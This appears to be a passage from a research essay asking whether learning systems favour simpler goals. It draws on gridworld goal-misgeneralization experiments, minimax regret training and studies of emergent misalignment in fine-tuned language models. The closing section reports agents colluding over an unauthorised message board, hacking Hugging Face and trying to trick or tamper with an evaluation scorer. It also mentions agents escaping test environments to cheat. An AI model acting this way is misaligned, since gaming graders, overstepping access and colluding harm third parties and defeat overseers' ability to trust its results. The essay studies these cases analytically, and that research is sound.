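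Shah and colleagues added several examples. In Monster Gridworld, an agent earns reward for apples and loses reward when a monster catches it, and each shield it picks up destroys one monster. They trained the agent in 25-step games, where monsters were nearly always present, and tested it in 200-step games. After destroying the monsters, it kept collecting shields and got fewer apples than an agent trained on the longer games.

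Another of their agents had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, which a partner usually showed it. When the researchers swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it and did far worse than an agent moving at random. It kept following even though it could observe that it was losing reward.

### Whether the learned goal was shorter

| Game | Intended goal | Learned goal | Is the learned goal shorter? | What else favoured it? |
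|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Get the coin | Move right | Probably, since it needs no concept of a coin | Moving right usually brought the reward closer |
| Cheese maze | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | Unclear, since each names one place | The corner never moved |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys and open some chests | Probably, since it ignores how many keys are enough | Every reward required a key |
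| Monster Gridworld | Collect apples, and shields while there are monsters | Collect apples and shields | Yes, since it drops a condition | Monsters were nearly always there |
| Coloured spheres | Visit spheres in the right order | Follow the partner | Probably, since it ignores which spheres gave reward | Training also made the agent predict the partner's position |

These are judgements made after the results were known, because none of the researchers measured a goal's description length. Langosco and colleagues expected proxy goals to be easier to learn, either because they use simpler features or because they provide reward more often. The second reason has nothing to do with description length. Armstrong and colleagues state that an AI selects the simplest goal compatible with its data, but they don't test this. Shah and colleagues say that their account "does not predict in advance"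 which goal an agent will learn. They also designed many of their examples to produce the wrong goal, so the table can't show how often agents learn the shorter goal.

Two writers asked in a forum post whether anyone could have predicted these results. They listed possible goals for CoinRun, Monster Gridworld and a third game, judged which were simplest, and suspected that agents generally learn the simplest goal that succeeds in training, because it fixes fewer of the network's parameters. This fits how the agents behaved, but the writers already knew the results. They suggested training a few hundred copies of a network and comparing the solutions, or randomising parts of each network to see which goals survive, but had no time to run either experiment.

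Their reasoning about CoinRun also depends on how they worded the intended goal. They described it as picking up the coin and going to the end of the level, which is bound to be a longer description than "go to the end". But touching the coin ends the level, so "get the coin" would have been enough, and it isn't obviously longer than "go to the end".

Monster Gridworld is a better case for description-length arguments, since one goal is the other with a condition removed, and almost any language would describe it more briefly. However, the agent's behaviour fell between what the two goals would produce. It collected more shields than it needed, but fewer than an agent that always preferred shields would have. A goal that fits this behaviour, like "prefer shields, but less strongly when there are no monsters", is longer than either. The result looks more like training that had only partly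 adjusted the agent's priorities than like a choice of the shortest goal.

In the third game, an agent earned reward by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. It first learned to chop any tree it found, and wiped them out. Much later it learned to chop only when at least seven were standing. In this game, simple behaviour did come before complex behaviour. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) measured the same order in a different gridworld. The paper extends singular learning theory to reinforcement learning and estimates λ, the local learning coefficient, during training. λ rose in steps as the agent's score improved.

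This is the closest thing to a measured description length for game-playing agents, but it describes the whole policy rather than the goal. In both games, the more complex policy also scored better, so neither result shows which of two goals an agent will learn when both score equally well.

Langosco and colleagues calculated code lengths to check whether an agent was pursuing any goal at all. They compared how probable the agent's path through a grid would be if it was heading for some square with how probable the path would be if it was following a fixed table of reactions. The negative logarithm of each probability is the length of a code for the path. A path to the wrong square had a length of 14.1 if they assumed a goal and 30 if they assumed a table. A path that was mostly random wandering had lengths of 72 and 69 respectively, so assuming a goal didn't shorten the code. This applies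 the idea that a goal is whatever makes behaviour short to describe. But they gave every square the same prior probability, which made all the possible goals equally long, so they couldn't use the method to detect a preference for shorter ones.

### Colour or shape

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered them a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. In the 102 trials where the agents could reach the gem without crossing the line, they chose the gem 89% of the time. They may have preferred colour because it is simpler than shape, but this result doesn't establish that.

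In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents to find out why this happens. They noticed that the game shrinks each image before the agent sees it, which hid the lines about half the time but the gems only about a fifth of the time. They built a smaller maze without this difference, and most agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line.

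The agent receives each image as three channels, which are grids of numbers for red, green and blue light. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line using either of those channels alone. In the green channel, a green line on a black background looks exactly like the yellow line from training, and a red line doesn't appear. Much of the apparent preference for colour over shape was therefore a preference for one channel over another.

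"Bright in the red channel" and "bright in the green channel" are equally long in any language that treats the channels alike, so a simplicity prior predicts that agents will learn each about equally often. On black backgrounds, agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green one, though many had no strong preference. With patterned backgrounds, the results for red and green lines differed much more. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspect that the patterns use the channels unevenly. If so, changing the background changed which goal the agents learned without changing the length of either description. We would expect this if agents learn whichever feature is easier to extract, as in the two-weight robot.

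The channels don't explain everything, since an agent's choice between red and green lines accounted for only 56% of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line. Rare results also appeared among agents that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the training levels. In a group of 512 agents trained to find a white line, exactly one highly capable agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A claim about which goal a training process favours therefore needs evidence from many runs.

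### Adding levels that separate the goals

In CoinRun, small changes to the coin's placement during training were enough to correct the goal agents learned. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, agents became far more likely to pursue it. Shah and colleagues placed the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each level, and their agents learned to find it anywhere in the level.

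As one commenter pointed out, an agent could instead have learned to move right in general and do something else in the unusual levels. But 2% of 100,000 levels is 2,000 exceptions, and just listing which levels they are takes about 14,000 bits, surely far more than "get the coin" takes. As with the networks that learned addition, the result only requires a bias toward learning a rule over a long list of exceptions.

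In the cheese maze, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the upper right corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agents relied on location until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer always led to the cheese.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few levels that separate the two goals may not be enough. Ordinary training tries to maximise the average score. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, the two goals disagree on one level in 1,000, and pursuing the proxy goal lowers the score on that level by 0.8. The average falls by 0.0008. If training stops once the average is within 0.01 of the best possible, an agent with the proxy goal meets that standard. They prove that this can happen whenever the share of separating levels is no larger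 than the shortfall training tolerates.

Their remedy is to train on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. This shortfall is called regret:

regret = best possible score on the level − agent's score on the level

Minimax regret training aims to minimize the agent's largest regret on any level. An adversary chooses the levels, and the agent learns to do better on them. If the agent pursues the proxy goal, its regret on a separating level is 0.8, and the adversary can choose such a level however rare they are. An agent whose largest regret is at most 0.01 must score within 0.01 of the best possible score on every level, including any it meets after training. Using regret instead of the lowest score keeps the adversary from choosing unsolvable levels, because the best possible score on those is also low, so the regret is small.

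This guarantee doesn't depend on how long either goal is. If training finds such an agent, a preference for shorter goals can't make it pursue a proxy goal that does badly on at least one level.

In practice, the adversary can't check every level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two methods that keep a store of levels on which the agent's regret seems high. One can store only levels that turn up in random sampling, while the other also makes small edits to stored levels. They compared these with ordinary training in three grid mazes:

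| Maze | Proxy goal | Share of separating levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese usually in the corner | Go to the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese usually on a dish | Go to the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Collect too many keys | About 10% |

In the corner maze, every regret-based method worked when 1% of levels were separating levels, and some worked with fewer. The editing method worked in all three mazes at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000, as long as it was given the best possible score on each level. A separate program calculated that score, which would rarely be possible for real tasks. When the editing method estimated that score from the agent's best results instead, it did worse than ordinary training in the maze with keys and chests. The agent seldom did well on levels with few chests, so the method underestimated how much better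 the agent could have done.

The dish maze results suggest that agents can learn a proxy goal even when it is no shorter to describe than the intended one. "Go to the cheese" and "go to the dish" each name one object, yet the agents went to the dish when too few training levels separated it from the cheese.

The corner maze also suggests that the Bayesian arithmetic used earlier is a poor guide to these agents. Suppose training covers 100,000 levels and 1% of them separate the goals. If each of these 1,000 levels provides 10 bits of evidence for the cheese, together they should offset a 10,000-bit advantage for the corner. "Go to the corner" can't plausibly be 10,000 bits shorter than "go to the cheese", but ordinary training with 1% separating levels still produced agents that went to the corner. This is probably because an agent that always runs to the corner rarely finds the cheese elsewhere,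 so it rarely gets the reward it needs to learn to look for it.

### Goals that no available level separates

Minimax regret training assumes that developers can train on separating levels and that the reward is correct there. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, study the case where no such levels are available. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both in every version of the environment that developers can use. They prove that, in such an environment, a training method that doesn't favor any optimally performing agent over another may produce one that pursues the wrong goal in new situations.

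One example is an agent that learns to judge whether code is correct from a human engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the agent could learn to report whether the code is correct or to report what the engineer would say. These goals differ only when a bug is too subtle for the engineer to notice, and the engineer can't label such code correctly. More labels of the same kind therefore won't distinguish the two goals, and neither will an adversary that can choose only among code the engineer can check.

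The theorem shows only that the wrong goal is possible. It assumes that training doesn't favor any agent over others that perform equally well, but according to the argument about description length, training does favor some of them. If we could measure this bias, we might be able to say how likely the wrong goal is.

### A direct test

None of these experiments changed the length of a goal's description while keeping everything else the same. A proper test would have to do this, and its designers would have to choose how to measure length before training, because any preference counts as simplicity in some description language, as *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) also notes.

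Suppose an agent collects objects that may have any of eight visible features, such as a stripe or a dot. Naming one feature takes 3 bits, so the short goal (collect objects with a stripe) takes 3 bits and the long goal (collect objects with a dot, a ring and a cross) takes 9. These counts leave out the bits needed to state how many features a goal names. In training, an object has a stripe exactly when it has a dot, a ring and a cross, so both goals lead to the same choices. Other objects have only one or two of those three features, so the agent can't succeed by looking for dots alone. In the test, some objects have only a stripe and others have only the dot, ring and cross.

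The researchers would also vary how easy the features are to see. In half of the runs, the stripe would be bold and the other features faint, and in the other half the reverse. They could check the features' visibility beforehand by measuring how quickly a new network learns to report each one separately. Agents should favour the short goal in both halves if length determines the result, or whichever goal uses the bold features if visibility does. Swapping the features between the two goals would guard against accidents like the colour channels. Both kinds of object should also be equally common and equally easy to reach.

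With hundreds of runs, the test could also measure how strong the preference is. Because the long goal takes 6 more bits to describe, the strong form of the reachability hypothesis predicts that 64 agents will learn the short goal for every one that learns the long goal. If the long goal named only two features, the ratio should fall to 8 to 1. The weaker form predicts no particular ratio. Researchers could then add separating levels until half of the agents learned the long goal, which would show how much training it takes to overcome the 6-bit difference.

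The researchers chose the language used to measure these lengths, and the network's own encoding might rank the goals differently. To check, they could train separate agents on each goal, using levels where only that goal earns reward, and estimate λ for both on the levels where the goals agree. This would give them two predictions, one from the number of bits and one from λ, to compare before training any agent on the ambiguous levels.

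## Do language models learn the simpler of two solutions?

Fine-tuning a language model means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on answers containing insecure code that the user hadn't asked for. The model then gave harmful replies to unrelated messages such as "I am bored". This broad change after narrow harmful training is called emergent misalignment. Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced it with other narrow datasets in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. They note that experts surveyed before the original result was published had not expected it.

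Suppose every training example is a medical question with a bad answer. A model could fit the data by learning "give bad advice about medicine" or "give harmful answers". No example covers another subject, so both rules fit the data equally well, as the delivery robot's goals did when every parcel was red. Models often learn something closer to the second rule.

### Forcing the narrow rule

One possible explanation is that the network can't represent the narrow rule. Soligo, Turner, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) ruled this out in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* by changing what training rewards. They added a penalty for changing the model's answers on other subjects:

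total loss = loss on the bad advice + β · D(original ‖ trained)

D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the original model's, and β sets how much weight D gets. Suppose the original model gives a harmless answer to a cooking question 99% of the time. If training lowers this to 60%, D is about 0.66 bits, but if training lowers it only to 98%, D is less than 0.005 bits. A model that becomes harmful in general therefore raises D on every subject other than medicine, while a model that gives bad advice only about medicine barely raises it on those subjects.

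With this penalty, models could learn the narrow rule. Soligo and colleagues then compared the efficiency and stability of the narrow and broad solutions. Efficiency is how low the loss on the bad advice gets for a given size of weight change. Stability is how little the loss rises when the solution is perturbed. The broad solution did better on both. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as showing that general misalignment is much easier to achieve than the narrow kind.

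### Size and precision

Efficiency and stability are related to description length, because a weight change takes more bits to write down if it is large or has to be precise. If fine-tuning changes n numbers, each by up to R in either direction, and each must be right to within about ε, the description takes roughly

n · log₂(R / ε) bits

The efficiency comparison is about R, the size of the changes a solution needs, and the stability comparison is about ε, the tolerance on those changes. In an invented example, the broad solution needs changes of size 8 with a tolerance of 1, and the narrow solution needs changes of size 16 with a tolerance of 0.5. For 1,000 numbers, the broad solution takes 3,000 bits and the narrow one takes 5,000. The local learning coefficient λ measures something close to stability.

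But the size of a change depends on which weights the network uses to compute its function. In a ReLU network, doubling the weights going into a unit and halving the weights coming out leaves every output the same. The function's shortest program is also unchanged, but the same later adjustment to the network's behaviour may now require a larger or smaller change to the weights. Efficiency also doesn't show whether gradient descent can find the solution, which was the problem with the ten-bit parity.

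If the broad solution reaches a lower loss with the same size of change, as in the efficiency result, gradient descent will tend to move towards it because doing so reduces the loss faster. This holds even if both solutions could eventually fit the data perfectly. A simplicity prior that only breaks ties between perfect solutions leaves this effect out.

The broad rule also has the shorter description. "Give harmful answers" is "give harmful answers about medicine" with a condition removed, much as in Monster Gridworld, where the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone. So we can't tell from this result alone whether models learn the broad rule because its description is shorter or because it requires a smaller change to the model. To separate these explanations, we need to know more about what the models learned.

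### How general the broad solution is

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai et al., 2026) tested 822 prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way, and found that the fine-tuned model was more harmful on some than on others. If the model had simply learned to be harmful, we would expect it to be about equally harmful on all of them. The paper also measured how far each prompt was from the fine-tuning data. This distance was one minus the cosine similarity between the prompt's activations and the average activations of the training prompts, both taken from the model before fine-tuning, so prompts that the original model represented in a similar way were close together.

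After fine-tuning, the models were most harmful on the prompts closest to the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance from the training data and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance rose. Before fine-tuning, it was −0.07.

The figure of −0.73 makes the relationship look tighter than it is for single prompts. Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time, which removes much of the scatter, and they report the best layer for each model, although many other layers showed the same pattern. A language model assigned the scores, which had a correlation of only about 0.6 with human scores. For the three advice datasets, the closest prompts also tended to be the most open-ended, so some of the effect may come from how much freedom a prompt allows. The closest prompts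 did not tend to be the most open-ended for the insecure code dataset, where the correlation with distance was also strong.

A very simple model shows why harm might fade with distance. Let a linear model's output be the product of its weights with a prompt's activations. One step of gradient descent on a training prompt x, with error e and step size η, adds η·e·x to the weights. The output on any other prompt z then changes by

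η · e · (x · z)

If the overlap x · z is 0.8 for a question about diet and 0.1 for a question about a train timetable, training on medical advice moves the first answer eight times as far as the second. The change spreads to whatever the model already represented similarly to the training examples, without any step that selects a rule about medicine or a rule about harm.

Zhang and colleagues found signs of the same thing in large models. They recorded how fine-tuning shifted the activations for training prompts, then used the main directions of these shifts to reconstruct the shifts for other prompts. With 128 directions, the cosine similarity between the reconstructed and real shifts was about 0.7 to 0.9. The reconstruction was more accurate for prompts that had overlapped more with the training prompts before fine-tuning. In a middle layer, this overlap accounted for about 84% of the variation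 in accuracy, compared with about 3% for overlap with random directions. In the last layer, it accounted for only 26%.

Li and colleagues also changed the format of the training data while keeping the content. For example, they turned bad medical advice into programming tasks whose code contained the same advice, and insecure code into answers to questions. The code format always produced less misalignment, by 52.5% on average. Describing the rule "give bad medical advice" takes about the same number of bits whether the advice appears in a sentence or in a program. But the format does change how close the examples are to the ordinary questions that researchers use to test for misalignment.

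This is the best evidence so far that the size of a change to a model predicts generalisation better than the length of a rule does. Any precise statement of a goal that produces less harm further from the training data would be longer than either "give harmful answers" or "give bad advice about medicine". But we would expect this pattern from a small change to a model that represents similar questions similarly.

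### Evil characters and misaligned directions

Some researchers explain emergent misalignment by saying that the model takes on an evil persona it learned from human writing. This would make the broad rule simple to learn, because the persona already exists and fine-tuning only has to activate it. Li and colleagues tested this by comparing fine-tuned models with models they made harmful by instructing them to be evil or by showing them eight harmful answers. All three kinds of model answered 2,000 unfiltered prompts.

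| How the model became harmful | Average harm score (0 to 100) | Average correlation with distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | 27.7 | −0.75 |
| Instruction to be evil | 49.9 | −0.08 |
| Eight harmful examples in the prompt | 17.5 | +0.43 |

Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not a switch to a general evil persona. However, the averages obscure large differences between models, with the correlation for the evil instruction ranging from −0.66 to +0.69. The same pattern could also arise if fine-tuning makes the persona more likely on prompts that resemble the training data. The comparison is still evidence against a persona that is either on or off for all prompts.

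A similar dispute concerns the inside of the network. Earlier, Soligo and colleagues (2025) found that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets had nearly the same "misalignment direction", a pattern of activations that makes a model more harmful when added and less harmful when removed. If every harmful dataset led to this one direction, we could think of it as a common goal that is easy for models to learn.

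Li and colleagues found that the directions models learned from datasets in the form of advice or chat were very similar, with a similarity of 0.77 between medical and financial advice in one model. The directions for medical advice and insecure code were nearly unrelated, with a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its share of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure code model's direction instead raised that share to 15.3%. So there may be several simple ways for a model to become broadly harmful, and the training data influence which one it learns.

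Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) give another reason to doubt that models learn "be harmful" in full generality in *An Emergent Mirage*. They gave fine-tuned models a standard set of dangerous requests that a safe model should refuse, and saw no strong sign of misalignment. The models mostly gave harmful answers to harmless questions and did not become much more willing to help with harmful ones.

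### Looking for a better solution by another route

Soligo and colleagues got the narrow solution by changing the loss. Zhang and colleagues asked whether training could reach a better-aligned solution by a different route, with the same loss. They fine-tuned the same model many times on risky financial advice, varying the learning-rate schedule, which sets the step size at each stage of training. They looked for pairs of runs in which one fitted the training data better and was also better aligned than the other.

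With 24 test questions, there seemed to be such runs, and the largest gap in alignment was 16 or 17 points out of 100. The gap shrank to about 4 points with 200 general questions, and to about 2 with 320 questions about harmful subjects. Most of the apparent improvement was noise from using too few questions. In general, runs that fitted the bad advice better were more misaligned, whichever schedule produced them.

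For this model and dataset, the result depended little on the path training took. This is mild evidence for low path dependence, but the schedules were fairly similar, and Zhang and colleagues point out that the runs may all have reached the same minimum, or different minima that are all misaligned. The result doesn't conflict with the success of the KL penalty, because the penalty changes which parameter settings have a low loss, while a new schedule changes how gradient descent moves across the loss surface.

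Zhang and colleagues also report a result that competition between two harmful rules doesn't explain. They fine-tuned models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers to chemistry questions from a public question-and-answer site. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the upvoted ones caused some too, even though a model can't have inferred "be harmful" from good chemistry answers.

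A likely explanation is forgetting. A chat model has been through safety training, and further training on almost anything can undo some of it, so that the model behaves more as it did before. If safety training was a small change, undoing part of it would be a small change too, and gradient descent could easily make it by accident. Emergent misalignment may therefore be a mixture of learning harmful behaviour and losing the training that had suppressed it.

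### Response length and realignment

Small accidents in the data can give a false impression of which goals are easy to learn. Rao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on bad financial advice, then on good financial advice, then on bad advice again. About 40 good examples were enough to remove most of the misalignment, and the second round of bad advice did not bring it back. One might have concluded that the aligned solution is much easier to reach than the misaligned one, or that a model that has returned to good behaviour will stay there.

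But the good answers in the dataset were much longer than the bad ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again. Response length largely explained why realignment had seemed quick and lasting. It did not explain the misalignment itself, which they reproduced with several setups.

Rao and colleagues also failed to find a reliable internal sign of the change. Turner and colleagues had linked the start of misalignment to a sudden turn in the direction the weights were moving. Rao and colleagues saw a turn at about step 200 of the first round of training, but it didn't coincide with a change in behaviour or appear in later rounds. They suggest that existing demonstrations make emergent misalignment look more robust than it is.

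The efficiency and stability of a narrow or broad solution depend on the dataset as well as on the rule. A broad solution might need a smaller weight change partly because of the length or format of the answers. Anyone claiming that harmfulness itself needs only a small weight change would have to repeat the measurements while varying those features.

### What pretraining makes cheap

A network with random weights has no concept of medicine or harm, but a language model starts fine-tuning with both concepts and many associations between them, having learned to predict an enormous amount of text in pretraining. The relevant description length is therefore closer to the conditional kind, which counts only the information needed in addition to the existing model. On this hypothesis, which goal a model learns depends on how hard each goal is to reach from its present weights, so the pretraining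 data partly determine which goals are easy to learn.

Pretraining would then change which goals have short descriptions, much as moving from language A to language B did for the delivery robot. If most of the people who give dangerous medical advice in the pretraining text are also dishonest in other ways, it may be simpler for a model to become generally dishonest than to become an adviser who is good on every subject except medicine.

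There is some evidence that the starting model matters in this way. Zhang and colleagues used activations on each test prompt from before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned the answer would be afterwards. The predictions accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation between prompts, whether the activations came from the chat model or from the pretrained model behind it. The pretrained model's alignment scores were weaker predictors. On the larger sets of questions, their correlation with the fine-tuned model's scores averaged about 0.3, which corresponds to about 9% of the variation. Zhang and colleagues note that if the starting model alone determined the outcome, different harmful datasets would cause nearly identical misalignment on each question, and they don't. They also cite Tice and colleagues (2026), who found that pretraining text about AI continues to influence a model's alignment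 after later training.

"Cheap" could become as empty as Carlsmith's trivial simplicity if people measured it only after seeing what a model had learned. Li and colleagues mostly avoid this because they can calculate the distance to the training data before fine-tuning, though they chose the best layer afterwards. Zhang and colleagues' predictions are less independent, since they fitted them to the scores of some fine-tuned answers and tested them on the others. Both methods predict which prompts will get harmful answers, not which of two goals a model will adopt.

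A more direct test would change the pretraining data. Researchers could take two copies of a pretrained model and train each a little further on stories about people who give bad medical advice. The stories would have the same length and format, but the people would be malicious in everything they do in one set, and kind and honest but badly informed in the other. The researchers would then use spare copies of each model to measure how large a weight change it needs to learn the narrow rule, when trained with the KL penalty, and the broad rule, when trained on harmful answers on many subjects. After taking these measurements, they would fine-tune the originals on the same bad medical advice.

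If the amount a model must change to learn a rule affects which rule it learns, the copy trained on text about malicious people should become broadly harmful more often, and the measured amounts of change should predict roughly how much more often. Description length in a fixed language predicts no difference, because the two rules are the same for both copies. If both copies became broadly harmful equally often despite needing different amounts of change, that would be evidence against the hypothesis that the amount of change matters.

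### Goals about the grader

The same hypothesis affects the older question of whether a system might come to care about its own reward. In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, a listener asked Hubinger whether a goal could easily point to the reward signal. He thought a system was "probably pretty unlikely" to care literally about reward, because reward is usually complex to specify in terms of the system's environment. It could mean the result of a formula or the value stored in some transistors, for instance. He expected the simplest target to be something the model already had a concept of, such as what humans want. He added that developers could train on cases in which the computer's record and the human's instructions conflict, which would penalise a system that cared only about the record.

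But language models learn about scores, graders and benchmarks from the text they predict, so a pointer to one of these concepts may be short. A goal about grading would then be much shorter to describe in a pretrained model than in a system that learned only from its environment.

More recent reports show models reasoning about their graders in some detail. The largest case is an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents in separate environments used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat in a cybersecurity evaluation,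 and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

The investigators read the agents' written reasoning to see why they had joined. The most common reason was to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it. The agents had read a paper about the evaluation and wrongly believed that the scorer would fail them for obvious cheating, so they worked hard to make their results look legitimate. They rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

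The Decoder, a news site, reports that METR has documented dozens more such incidents across the major AI companies, and that Anthropic has described agents that escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks. Such cheating is also linked to emergent misalignment. Rao and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Taylor and colleagues, which found that models trained to exploit flawed scoring on harmless tasks went on to misbehave more broadly.

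These reports are evidence that models have the concept of a grader and can reason about one, but they don't show that the agents had a goal about grading. An agent would have had reason to study the scorer whether it wanted to complete its task, get a high score, or get something else that a high score would help it obtain. The scorer also belonged to one evaluation, so a goal about it would differ from a goal about the reward that had trained the agents.

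The reports also don't test whether such a goal was simple. If exploiting a flawed scorer had earned reward earlier in training, training would have favoured it even without a bias towards short goals or small changes. The first agent to use the message board had concluded that it couldn't complete its task legitimately, so the situation gave the agents a reason to cheat. The investigation covered about a week of activity, chosen because something had gone wrong, so it is a poor guide to how often training produces agents like these.

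Even the agents' motive was hard to establish. The Decoder had earlier reported OpenAI's account that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the benchmark. The investigators, working from about 1,300 transcripts, found that this was one reason among several and not the most common. METR now wants AI companies to investigate the motives behind such incidents and how training and deployment produced them. To learn anything about simplicity from these cases, researchers would need to know which other goals would have earned the same reward in training, and how large a change from the pretrained model each required.
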